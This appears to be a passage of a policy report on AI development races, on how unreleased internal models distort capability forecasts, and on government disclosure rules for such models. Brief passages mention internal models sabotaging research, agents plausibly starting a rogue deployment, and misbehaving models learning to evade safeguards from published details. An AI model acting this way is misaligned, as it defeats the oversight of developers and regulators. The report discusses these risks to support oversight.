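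### Sharing methods and sharing results

Bostrom argues in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that if developers publish their algorithms and code, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them end up near the front. The leader might then be unable to pause without losing its lead. Suppose that making an advanced system safe takes six months of work that can't begin until the rest of the system is finished. A leader with a year's advantage can do this work and stay ahead, but a leader with a month's advantage has to give up its lead or skip the work. A close race also rules out safety measures that make a system much slower or less capable.

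A larger group of close competitors is also more likely to include a reckless one. If each independently has a 10% chance of going ahead without adequate safeguards, the chance that at least one does is 19% with two competitors and 65% with ten.

This argument is a reason to keep methods secret, but a much weaker reason to hide that an advance exists. Bostrom considers openness about capabilities separately and finds its effects mixed. Such openness helps governments and the public prepare, and more accurate forecasts of danger could attract money to safety research when that research is most needed. But openness about capabilities may also intensify the race. He thinks openness about safety techniques is clearly good, provided it doesn't reveal too much else.

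The argument for secret methods also assumes that the leader would use its extra time for safety. A developer that doubles its lead by hiding a training method might use all the extra time to build the next model. Secrecy also shuts out independent researchers, who may notice dangers that a developer would rather not see. Bostrom points out that developers can fool themselves more easily about whether a system is safe than about whether it works, because capability tests give clearer results.

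### When luck decides the race

In Armstrong's model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. Their model has two states developing a dangerous military technology, and the first state wins with probability

e^(*mk*₁) / (e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂))

where *k*₁ and *k*₂ are the states' scores and *m* measures how *decisive* the race is. If *m* is zero, each state has an even chance whatever it does. A state that leads by 0.3 wins 65% of the time when *m* is 2, 86% when it is 6 and 99.8% when it is 20.

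More decisive races are usually more dangerous because a small sacrifice of safety raises the chance of winning by more. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is riskier than private information only in highly decisive races between states with high enmity. In an illustration with *µ* at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public information is safer below an *m* of about 6 and riskier above it.

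States that know they are equally capable have the most to gain from cutting safety in a decisive race, where luck matters little. As luck becomes more important, they gain much less from this and soon restore their precautions. A weak state that knows only its own capability changes its behaviour more slowly. Even in a very decisive race, the extra danger from public information can be tiny. For the same values of *µ* and enmity, the formulas for a race without luck give a risk of about 49% both when capabilities are public and when each state knows only its own.

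It isn't obvious how decisive AI development is. If progress comes mostly from training larger models with known methods, a developer with more computing power can be fairly sure of staying ahead, and *m* is high. If it depends on new methods, a smaller company might find them first. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that a race becomes more decisive as researchers grow more certain about what the work requires. Their example is the atomic bomb. Estimates in 1939 and 1940 of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from a pound to 44 tons, but by 1942 the American government could forecast how long the remaining work would take.

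They also compare historical races. Sputnik publicly showed the United States that it was slightly behind in a close race, and the government sped up its satellite programme, which had been a low priority. South Africa secretly built one nuclear weapon by 1979 and five more by 1990 without setting off a race. In the missile gap, by contrast, secrecy led the Americans to race harder.

These cases fit the model but are weak evidence for it, because they mostly show how hard states raced, while the model is about how many precautions they gave up. South Africa may also have avoided a race because it had no close competitor, regardless of what others knew. The Second World War is a better example of secrecy making a state hurry unnecessarily. Albert Einstein said in 1947 that if he had known Germany would fail, "I would have done nothing for the bomb."

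The risk of disaster in the model is higher when the loser can cause one too. This seems realistic for AI, since any developer that builds a powerful internal AI system could lose control of it. If each team's precautions count equally towards overall safety, each team gets only half the benefit of its own precautions. In the first two-team example above, this raises the risk from zero to 50% when neither team has any information.

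### Who will stop first?

In the models described so far, each side chooses its precautions once and can't respond to what the other does. In two 2026 papers, Fudenberg and Koh study companies that can watch each other and react.

*Racing to Ruin* models two firms that advance at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. Until both have stopped, they risk a disaster that would end both firms' profits. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past the point where it would want to stop even if its rival had stopped. A firm can safely stop there because it knows the other will see this and stop too.

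Slow detection undermines this reasoning. If one firm stops, its rival keeps advancing and the danger continues until the rival detects the stop. If detection takes long enough, neither firm wants to stop first, and there is an equilibrium in which both race forever and disaster is certain.

However, the delay in detecting a stop may have to be very long to sustain endless racing. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 0.5 per period, its rival's progress lowers them at 0.25, and firms discount the future at a rate of 0.1. While either firm is advancing, a disaster arrives after one period on average. Endless racing is an equilibrium only if detecting a stop takes more than 15 periods on average, because these firms value a safe future so highly that they will accept a long wait for their rival to follow. If they discounted the future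 at a rate of 1, a delay of one and a half periods would be enough to sustain the race.

That calculation assumes each firm is sure the other would stop once it knew. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a firm that thinks its rival may race no matter what. Faster detection can then make things worse, because it gives the firm more reason to wait for proof that the rival has stopped.

The table shows what each plan is worth to a firm, as a multiple of its current profit per period. It uses the same numbers as above and assumes each rival has a 1 in 12 chance of being willing to stop. The second column also assumes that a willing rival stops at the same moment.

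| Average time to detect a stop | Stop together | Wait for proof | Stop first | Race forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 periods | 1.51 | 1.47 | 0.89 | 1.18 |
| 1 period | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| Half a period | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.18 |

With a delay of three periods, an understanding to stop together can hold, because waiting for proof is worth slightly less than stopping together. With a delay of one period, each firm would rather wait for proof. Neither will stop first, because racing forever is worth more, so both race until disaster. With a delay of half a period, stopping first is better than racing forever, so one firm can stop first and the other can follow.

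This result depends on how much the firms distrust each other. With these numbers, faster detection does harm only if each firm thinks there is roughly a 7% to 12% chance that the other is willing to stop. Firms with more confidence in each other can stop at every delay in the table. With a disaster rate of 0.6 instead of 1, the range is about 34% to 42%. An AI executive could plausibly think there is about a 40% chance that a rival is willing to stop, but we would need to know a lot about executives' beliefs to predict that better monitoring would backfire.

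Two of the model's assumptions matter more for AI. The first is that stopping is permanent, whereas an AI company could resume training within days. Fudenberg and Koh note that if firms can resume, the threat of resuming might help them stop earlier, but it might also keep them racing past the usual limit. The second is that existing technology is safe once everyone stops. If a dangerous system remains dangerous, stopping removes only the additional risk from further progress. A severe but constant risk would then give no one a reason to stop. With profits rising at 0.5 per period, firms would stop only if the risk grew faster than that.

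### How long a lag can pacing survive?

Companies could also slow down without stopping by *pacing*, which means holding capability growth to the speed at which safety work advances. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, safety advances at a fixed speed *g*, and each firm can develop at any speed from 0 to 1. There is no risk as long as the more advanced firm stays at or below the level that safety work has reached. Above that level, disasters arrive at a *hazard rate* *λ*.

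A firm that cheats by secretly returning to full speed builds a lasting lead of *L*(1 − *g*) during a deployment lag of *L*, before its rival can respond. The model measures each plan's value from the time when the firm's current work reaches the market, as a multiple of its profits then. If the hazard is constant, pacing is worth

*P* = 1 / [*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*)]

and cheating is worth

*B*(*L*) = (1 − e^(−*cL*))/*c* + e^(−*cL*)/(*λ* + *r* − *α* + *β*), where *c* = *λ* + *r* − *α* + *βg*.

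Here *r* is the discount rate, *α* is the rate at which a firm's own capability raises its profits, and *β* is the rate at which its rival's capability lowers them. The first part of *B*(*L*) is what the cheating firm earns before its rival notices, and the second is what it earns after that. Pacing can last only if *B*(*L*) is no greater than *P*.

With *α* = 1, *β* = 0.5, *g* = 0.5 and *r* = 1, pacing is worth 1.33. If the hazard is 0.3 and the rival notices immediately, cheating is worth 1.25, so neither firm cheats. With a lag of 0.5, cheating is worth 1.39, so the firms stop pacing. The *critical lag*, at which pacing and cheating are worth the same, is about 0.29. This lag is much longer when racing is more dangerous.

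| Hazard when capability outruns safety | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | Pacing fails at any lag |
| 0.30 | 0.29 |
| 0.35 | 0.64 |
| 0.40 | 1.13 |
| 0.45 | 1.96 |
| 0.50 or more | Pacing can last at any lag |

The lag therefore matters only when racing is moderately dangerous. If racing is fairly safe, firms race even when they can see everything. If it is dangerous enough, a firm keeps pacing without watching its rival, because the extra profits from cheating wouldn't outweigh the risk to itself.

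The speed of safety research has a large effect on the critical lag. Halving that speed from 0.5 to 0.25 means that pacing gives up more growth. This reduces the critical lag from 1.13 to 0.08 at a hazard of 0.4, and makes pacing impossible at a hazard of 0.3. Companies that want to slow down together may therefore gain as much from faster safety work as from closer monitoring.

To compare these lags with real ones, we need to know how long the model's unit of time is. If it is a year, the critical lag is about three and a half months at a hazard of 0.3 and thirteen and a half months at 0.4. The six weeks for which Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview secret would be shorter than both. If the unit is three months, the critical lags are less than four weeks and about 15 weeks, so six weeks would exceed the critical lag at the lower hazard. Nobody has measured the hazard or the other rates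 well enough to choose between these cases.

In the model, a hidden AI system earns nothing and endangers nobody during the lag before its developer deploys it. In reality, internal systems help with research, so a cheating company could build its lead faster than the model allows, which makes pacing harder to sustain. But internal systems can also be dangerous before deployment, so a company that cheated might face the risk sooner, which makes cheating less attractive.

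Shortening the lag also wouldn't make racing companies slow down. Fudenberg and Koh find that joint racing remains an equilibrium at every lag, even where pacing is possible. A company that expects its rivals to keep racing may do best to race too, however well it can see what they are doing. Transparency can help companies keep to an understanding they have already reached.

Danger encourages a firm to hold back only if doing so reduces the risk enough. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), rivals race however large the catastrophe would be, because waiting is worth little when a rival may get there first, and a firm that held back would still suffer if a rival caused the disaster. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, a firm can expect its rival to hold back too, so holding back does reduce the risk.

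### Knowing who is ahead, and knowing who has cheated

The models disagree mainly because they deal with different information. In Armstrong's model, teams learn who is ahead, and by how much, before making their only choice. No team can promise to be careful on the condition that the other is, or respond if the other is careless. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the firms know they start level. They need to find out whether the other firm has stopped, or has kept to the agreed speed.

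Both arguments can be right about the same companies at different times. While companies race without an agreement, news that they are nearly level could lead them to cut safety tests. If they later agree to slow down, similar news could reassure each that the others have complied. An agreement may also leave them closer together than before. If it then broke down, they would be level and know it, which is the most dangerous position in Armstrong's model.

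Ignorance of a rival's position might also encourage caution. When Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, it apparently thought it was much further ahead of OpenAI than it was. If it had known how close OpenAI was, it might have felt more pressure to release the model widely. It might equally have proposed a joint delay, because it would have known which company it had to persuade. The teams in Armstrong's model can't propose a joint delay.

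The static model fits some of the leading developers' behaviour fairly well. They are close in capability, they compete intensely, and a safety test can delay a release. But they choose between speed and safety again with every new system, and losing one round doesn't put them out of the race. Precautions also don't always reduce performance, since customers want systems that do what they ask. Because of these differences, the model probably overstates the risk of an ordinary release. It may better describe a final sprint towards a system that companies expect to give its owner a permanent advantage.

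The dynamic models fit better if companies want to slow down but don't trust each other. However, they assume that firms agree on how dangerous the technology is and can tell when capability has outrun safety. AI companies disagree about both. Suppose one company puts the hazard at 0.4 and another at 0.2. In the worked example, the first would keep to a pacing agreement for any lag up to 1.13, but the second would break the agreement even if the first could see everything the second did. There are also more than two developers, and an agreement among most of them gives the rest a chance to catch up.

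It may be possible to check that AI companies are holding back without telling rivals who is ahead. An inspector could confirm that a company's internal models were below an agreed capability limit without publishing their scores, and a confidential report to a regulator might work similarly. These checks would be less useful once every company had reached the limit, because confirming that they had all kept to it would also reveal that they were tied.

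### The calls for pacing in 2026

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Fudenberg and Koh take these remarks as evidence that each company would rather slow down if its rivals did the same.

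In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement urging the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools that pacing would require. In September, Amodei published an essay arguing for slower development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. According to *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk soon voiced support. Critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect the companies already in the lead.

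These statements make pacing more plausible because they give companies a shared idea of what to aim for. The number of employees who signed also suggests that a company secretly breaking an agreement might have trouble keeping its staff quiet. But an executive risks very little by supporting joint restraint, and could sign the same statement whether they intended to slow down or hoped that only the others would. The critics' warning also points to a possible commercial motive for a market leader, since a general slowdown could preserve its lead.

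METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had sped up by the autumn shows how little competitors can learn about a company's actual speed from its public call for restraint. That speed is hard to measure without inside access. The finding doesn't show that Amodei was insincere, because in the model, a firm that would much rather pace still races if it expects its rival to race.

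## How does hidden progress distort AI forecasts?

METR needed inside access to find out how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Most forecasters have to estimate the trend from the test results and release dates of released models. Hidden progress can mislead them about how capable the best systems are and how fast those systems are improving.

### How forecasters build a trend

The best-known trend comes from METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which timed skilled people on software tasks and gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's *time horizon* is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR plots the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* puts the doubling time at about four months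 on METR's newer set of tasks, down from METR's earlier estimate of seven months for 2019 to 2025.

According to Fox's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, the International AI Safety Report uses this chart as a key reference. But a release date only shows when customers could use a capability, and the developer may have had it for months by then. This lag matters a lot to a forecaster who wants to know when a developer will first have some future ability, but if it stays constant, it doesn't affect forecasts of when customers will get that ability.

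### The wrong level and the wrong speed

If ability doubles every *D* months and the lag is *L* months, outsiders underestimate the best internal model by a factor of 2^(*L*/*D*), as given earlier. With a doubling time of four months, a three-month lag gives a factor of 1.7, and a nine-month lag gives 4.8.

For comparison, METR (2026) says that its time horizon estimates for individual models have historically had an error of about a factor of two in each direction, and more for recent models. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% range from under two hours to over 20. A three-month lag is therefore smaller than the uncertainty about any single model. But random errors partly cancel out over many models, while the lag always makes the frontier look less advanced than it is.

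A constant lag between developing and releasing models shifts the trend line without changing its slope, but a changing lag distorts the slope too. Suppose ability inside a company doubles every four months, and the lag grows from three months to nine over two years of releases. The company then developed the first and last of these models 18 months apart, and ability doubled four and a half times in between. Outsiders see those doublings spread over 24 months and measure a doubling time of 5.3 months. In general, if the true doubling time is *D* and the lag grows by *g* months for every month of releases, the measured doubling time is *D*/(1 − *g*).

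| Change in lag over 24 months of releases | Internal progress that outsiders see | Measured doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinks by 6 months | 30 months' worth | 3.2 months |
| None | 24 months' worth | 4.0 months |
| Grows by 6 months | 18 months' worth | 5.3 months |
| Grows by 12 months | 12 months' worth | 8.0 months |

A forecast can contain both errors. Suppose that after those two years the best released model handles 16-hour tasks, and a government wants to know when a developer will have a model that handles tasks 64 times as long, or about half a working year. That takes six more doublings, or 32 months at the released models' rate of 5.3 months each. Inside the company, six doublings take 24 months, and it had its first 16-hour model nine months ago, so it will reach the target in 15 months. A forecaster who subtracted the nine-month lag from 32 months would predict 23 months,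 which is still eight months late because the forecast uses the slower rate of the released models.

The opposite error occurs when a company releases what it has been holding back. If the lag drops from nine months to three in a single release, the public sees six months of progress at once. Ability appears to jump by a factor of 2.8, though nothing sudden happened inside the company. A forecaster who fitted a trend to the year around that release would see 18 months of progress in 12 and estimate a doubling time of 2.7 months.

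When the lag between pretraining and release shrinks, released models appear to improve faster than internal ones. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) noted in *Timelines Forecast* that GPT-4 had reportedly come out seven months after pretraining, and xAI's Grok 3 only one month after. They treated the shrinking lag as a reason to expect faster growth, but later marked the argument as mistaken. GPT-4 and Grok 3 came out 23 months apart, but on these figures their developers finished pretraining them 29 months apart. If the doubling time measured from release dates was four months over that period, the doubling time measured from the end of pretraining was about five. However, two models from different companies aren't enough to show that the lag was shrinking, and models also improve between pretraining and release.

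The lag also hides the results that would be most useful for choosing between forecasts. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fits four reasonable curves to METR's results and finds that they match the past equally well but give very different forecasts. For example, one curve could have a constant doubling time of four months, and another a doubling time that starts at four months and shortens by 10% at each doubling, which is how Lifland and Jurkovic model accelerating progress. After ten months, the two curves differ by only 17%, far less than the error on one measurement. After 19 months they differ by a factor of 2.6, but if the lag is nine months, outsiders at that point have only the first ten months of data.

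### Results chosen to impress

Companies choose which of their models' results to publish. Suppose a company tests a model in ten fields, and the results vary around the model's typical ability with a standard deviation of one doubling. On average, the best of the ten will be about one and a half doublings above typical. With a four-month doubling time, a company that publicises only this result makes its model look six months more advanced than it is. That could exactly cancel a six-month lag, but outsiders couldn't tell whether it had.

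The scores that companies publish seem mostly honest. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, ran its own tests of models from 2023 to 2025 on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and most developers' reported scores were close to Epoch's. This is good evidence against widespread exaggeration, but it doesn't show how many less flattering tests the companies ran and didn't report. Similarly, a company that announces proofs of 50 math problems may have tried 100 or 10,000, so its model's success rate could be 50% or 0.5%.

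A company that worries more about rivals or regulators than about investors may choose to publish results that make its progress look slower. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said its research had accelerated by less than a factor of two. Brinsa reports that METR later calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version, but a reader of the public version could just as easily have guessed 1.5.

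### What forecasters correct for

METR publishes a model's time horizon only once the model is public. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns readers not to treat its results as "a complete record of the most capable models", partly because it lacks the staff to test everything. It added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on May 8, 2026, ten weeks after Anthropic's staff began using the model. At the same time, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Outsiders would therefore have trouble measuring the gap for the strongest models even if companies released everything at once.

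METR's staff sometimes know more than their chart shows, since four companies gave them access to internal models in February and March. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026), none of these models was significantly more capable than the best models publicly documented as of May 19. This suggests that people who read the companies' publications learn about new capabilities a few months late, though the models may have existed for some time before METR saw them. The publicly documented models also include ones like Mythos Preview, which the public could read about but not use.

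Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and lists each model's release date. It also finds that since January 2026, the best models that anyone can download have been four months behind the best closed ones on average. That comparison includes only released models. If the closed developers' internal models are three months ahead of their released ones, the downloadable models are seven months behind the true frontier.

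Of these groups, only the AI Futures Project, which published Lifland and Jurkovic's forecast, subtracts an explicit lag. Lifland and Jurkovic forecast when a company would have, internally, an AI that could do all the coding of its best engineer much faster and more cheaply. They extrapolated from released models, then subtracted a lag with a median of 1.2 months and an 80% range from about a week to six months. Subtracting the lag accounts for internal models being ahead of released ones, but it doesn't correct the slope of the extrapolated trend.

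The correction is much smaller than the forecast's other uncertainties. Lifland's overall median was 2030, Jurkovic's was 2028, and a group of professional forecasters had a median of 2033. A programming error found later had shifted one model's median by about nine months. The project's newer forecasts also use company revenue and estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers. Estimates from inside AI companies can reflect models that outsiders haven't seen.

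### Do insiders forecast better?

After announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic overestimated its lead over OpenAI. This is the clearest example of a forecast that failed because of an unreleased model. Anthropic's staff knew all about their own internal models, but that didn't help them judge OpenAI's.

METR's November assessment used internal data to estimate that Anthropic's pace of improvement had roughly doubled. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the figures. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, the company's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. Progress that took two years at the old pace would take about 17 months at 1.4 times that pace and less than 13 months at 1.9 times.

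Hidden progress is only one possible reason for the difference. METR had doubts about Anthropic's earlier scores, and it also suggested that other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests. Mowshowitz writes that the assessment led many people to expect powerful AI sooner, which suggests that their forecasts had lagged because they relied on public information. But he thought the acceleration was already obvious, so people didn't need internal data to notice it.

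Buck and Anders cite the Chinchilla scaling laws as an example of inside knowledge that would have improved forecasts. These laws describe how best to divide computing power between a bigger model and more training data, and staff at Anthropic and OpenAI knew them before DeepMind published them. But the response to ChatGPT seems to have surprised even the people who built it. If ability doubles every four months, the two and a half months of foresight that Buck and Anders attribute to insiders corresponds to a factor of about 1.5 in ability.

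That estimate comes from informal conversations, and Buck would like to see a proper survey. But when METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk. The sample was small, and earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. A more informative study would compare how accurately employees and outsiders forecast the same test results. Insiders would probably do better on results due within a few months, but their advantage should mostly disappear for results several years away, because the relevant models don't exist yet.

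### Who bears the cost

Governments need time to write rules. In the earlier example, forecasters expected a capability in 32 months and it arrived in 15. If a rule takes 18 months to prepare, a government that trusted the forecast could wait 14 months before starting, and the rule would come into force 17 months after the capability arrived. Even if the government started immediately, the rule would be three months late.

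When safety researchers choose projects, they have to guess what future models will be like. Someone who spends a year studying a fault in released models may find that companies had fixed it in their internal ones, or had moved to a kind of model that doesn't have it. Buck and Anders warn that as progress speeds up, being two months behind might make much of a researcher's work irrelevant. They also worry that companies or governments could make irreversible decisions before the public is consulted.

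Investors who underestimate internal progress may hold on to shares in companies whose products AI is about to replace. If an AI company releases an advance it had held back and investors mistake this for a permanent acceleration in progress, they may pay too much for the company.

Rival developers can judge hidden progress better than others can, because they can look at their own internal models and guess that competitors have something similar. They can still underestimate a rival, as Anthropic did, or overestimate one, as the United States did with Soviet missiles during the supposed "missile gap."

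### Indirect signals

Outsiders can look for signs of internal progress that don't depend on a release. Data centres are hard to hide, but their size doesn't show what a company uses them for. To estimate how much computing power goes to research, an outsider has to subtract what customers use from the total. If the total is 100 units, give or take 10, and customers use 60, give or take 12, the remainder is 40, give or take about 16. Progress can also accelerate without showing up in the total. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain Anthropic's faster progress.

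Hiring is even harder to interpret. If an internal model doubles what each engineer can do, a company might hire fewer engineers because it needs fewer, or more because each is now worth more to it.

Revenue is easier to measure, but it comes from products already on sale. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. Todd notes that OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic became a larger part of it, even without either company speeding up.

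Published proofs are probably the best of these signals, because outsiders can check them even if nobody outside has used the model that produced them. A proof also shows that the model had the necessary ability by the time the proof was published. But it provides little evidence of the model's skill at coding or AI research, which matters more for predicting how soon the next model will arrive.

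## What must developers tell governments about unreleased models?

Governments can order developers to report hidden progress instead of inferring it from data centres and revenue. California has required some reports on internal models since January 2026, and a similar New York law starts in January 2027. The European Union's rules mostly concern models on the market. Three proposals in the US Congress would go further, but none is law.

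### Danger before release

Product safety rules usually apply when a product goes on sale, and AI companies' early safety policies followed the same pattern. In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued that testing a model just before release is too late, because a powerful model still inside the company can harm people who have never used it. Thieves could steal its weights, employees could misuse it, or the model could pursue goals nobody intended, for example by sabotaging research. Testing before release makes sense for cars and children's toys because they mainly endanger the people who buy them.

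METR added that training a model is harder to undo than releasing it. A company can withdraw a model from sale, but the weights remain worth stealing as long as they exist. The public also benefits from knowing what hidden models can do. For example, people who know that a model can produce photorealistic pictures of any scene can be more suspicious of the pictures they see. At a minimum, METR wanted companies to test models for dangerous capabilities before using them widely inside the company. It accepted that companies need not share everything, and that secrecy partly protects a model from theft.

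When METR published this argument, the dangers were mostly predictions. In 2026, METR ran an exercise inside four companies and found that internal agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, which gave the argument more support.

### California and New York

California's governor signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The law defines a frontier model as one whose training takes more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. It places the heaviest duties on frontier model developers whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

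California's *SB 53* requires such a developer to publish a report on a new frontier model by the time it makes the model available to outsiders. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The law defines catastrophic risk, roughly, as a risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The developer sends a summary every three months or on "another reasonable schedule", according to a bill analysis from the California Legislature. These summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law.

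Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, which probably counted as a release, so a public report was due by then. During the six weeks when only Anthropic's staff had the model, the only routine report that could have mentioned it was a quarterly summary. If that summary was equally likely to be due on any day of a 91-day quarter, there was only a 46% chance that it was due within those 42 days.

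Developers also largely decide what goes into a summary. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out that neither SB 53 nor the EU's code of practice specifies what information about internal use a developer must disclose.

California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, such as failing to send a required summary. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in less than an hour.

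New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, also requires confidential quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use. Amendments have since brought it close to California's law. Developers will send the summaries to an office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) compared the New York and California laws with an Illinois bill that was awaiting the governor's signature in June 2026. Only the Illinois bill required outside audits.

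### Europe's rules follow the market

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine developers for breaking them since August 2026. The strictest duties cover models that pose a *systemic risk*. The Act presumes that a model does if its training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Companies plan large training runs in advance, so the Commission can hear about a model before it is finished. But the Commission learns only how much computing power the training takes, not what the model can do.

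The Act doesn't cover research and development before a model goes on the market. Under one of its recitals, which are explanatory notes, the duties also should not apply to a model that its developer uses purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product and do not affect people's rights. It isn't clear how this applies to a model like Anthropic's Model 2, which staff were using heavily for coding and generating data. If that data helped train a product, the Commission could argue that Model 2 was essential to that product. Anthropic could reply that it would have made the product anyway, with other data.

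Most leading developers have signed the Commission's code of practice, a voluntary way to show that they comply with the Act, but Meta refused. Signatories give the Commission's AI Office a report on each model by the time it goes on sale. Charnock and colleagues note that the report must describe how the company has used the model, including to develop or evaluate other models. The office therefore often learns about internal use only after it has happened.

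Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts California's published disclosures with the EU's, which go directly to regulators. The European Commission can also demand documents and run its own evaluations of a model. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $10 billion in revenue could be fined up to $300 million.

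### A federal duty that lasted less than fifteen months

The United States once required broader reporting. In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry. Companies training or intending to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations had to tell the Commerce Department about their plans, how they protected the weights, and the results of their safety tests. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological data.

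The duty applied whether or not the company meant to sell the model. Companies sent their first reports in early 2024, and that September the department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports that would also cover plans for the next six months. It never finalised the rule, and President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office.

The 2023 order required developers to give the government test results and advance notice of training, while SB 53 requires only a summary of the developer's own assessment. Since then, another executive order has set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

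| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code | US order of 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Starts January 1, 2027 | In force | Revoked in January 2025 |
| What triggers the duty | Training above 10²⁶ operations; revenue above $500 million | Much the same as California | Training above 10²⁵ operations, for models on the EU market | Training above 10²⁶ operations, under way or planned |
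| Does it reach internal use? | Yes, through risk summaries | Yes, through risk summaries | Mostly in reports at release | Yes |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | European Commission | Commerce Department |
| How often | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | Every three months | Within two weeks of the threshold, then at release, with updates | Ongoing; quarterly under the unfinished rule |
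| What stays confidential | Internal-use summaries and incident reports | Internal-use summaries | Most of what the Commission receives | Most of what companies reported |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide revenue, or €15 million if higher | $10,000 and a year in prison |

### Three proposals in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The proposals differ in who would examine an unreleased model, and when.

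The July version of the FRONTIER Act would require developers above a certain size to report catastrophic risks from their models, including risks from internal use, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The very largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire a licensed private verification organisation and give it unredacted records on request.

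If the inspectors found an imminent catastrophic risk, they would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary, who could suspend the model's development or internal use. Breaking the reporting rules could cost $1 million a day, and defying an emergency order $10 million a day. In November, Trahan published a revised version that no longer overrides stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues say it contains no binding federal safety standards.

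Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on December 3, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and it relies on independent organisations for testing. As Hashim and colleagues describe the bill, approval is tied to release, so a developer would not need it for a model kept in-house.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would give the government the most direct access. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use and again before release. They could notice a capability gain that a quarterly summary left out. CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, could also require companies to keep capability growth within set limits.

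The power to halt a dangerous model would come almost immediately, but most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months. If the length of the tasks AI can do doubles every four months, models could by then handle tasks about 23 times as long as at the start.

### What a useful report would contain

Charnock and colleagues propose questions that developers should answer about models they use for important internal work, such as AI research or maintaining the company's infrastructure. Models that are also on sale count if the company uses them for such work. They sort the questions into four categories and consider the burden disclosure would place on the developer in each.

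| Category | Examples of what a developer would disclose | Competitive cost | Other costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Test scores; how internal models differ from public ones; share of computing power they use | Rivals learn about research strategy and new training runs, and may speed up | Running the tests |
| Usage | What tasks the models do; how long they run without human direction | Rivals learn how the company works and may find new uses to copy | Criticism if models have too much autonomy |
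| Safety measures | How the company monitors models, and whether its safeguards survived testing | Small | Attackers or misbehaving models could learn how to evade the safeguards; weak results are embarrassing |
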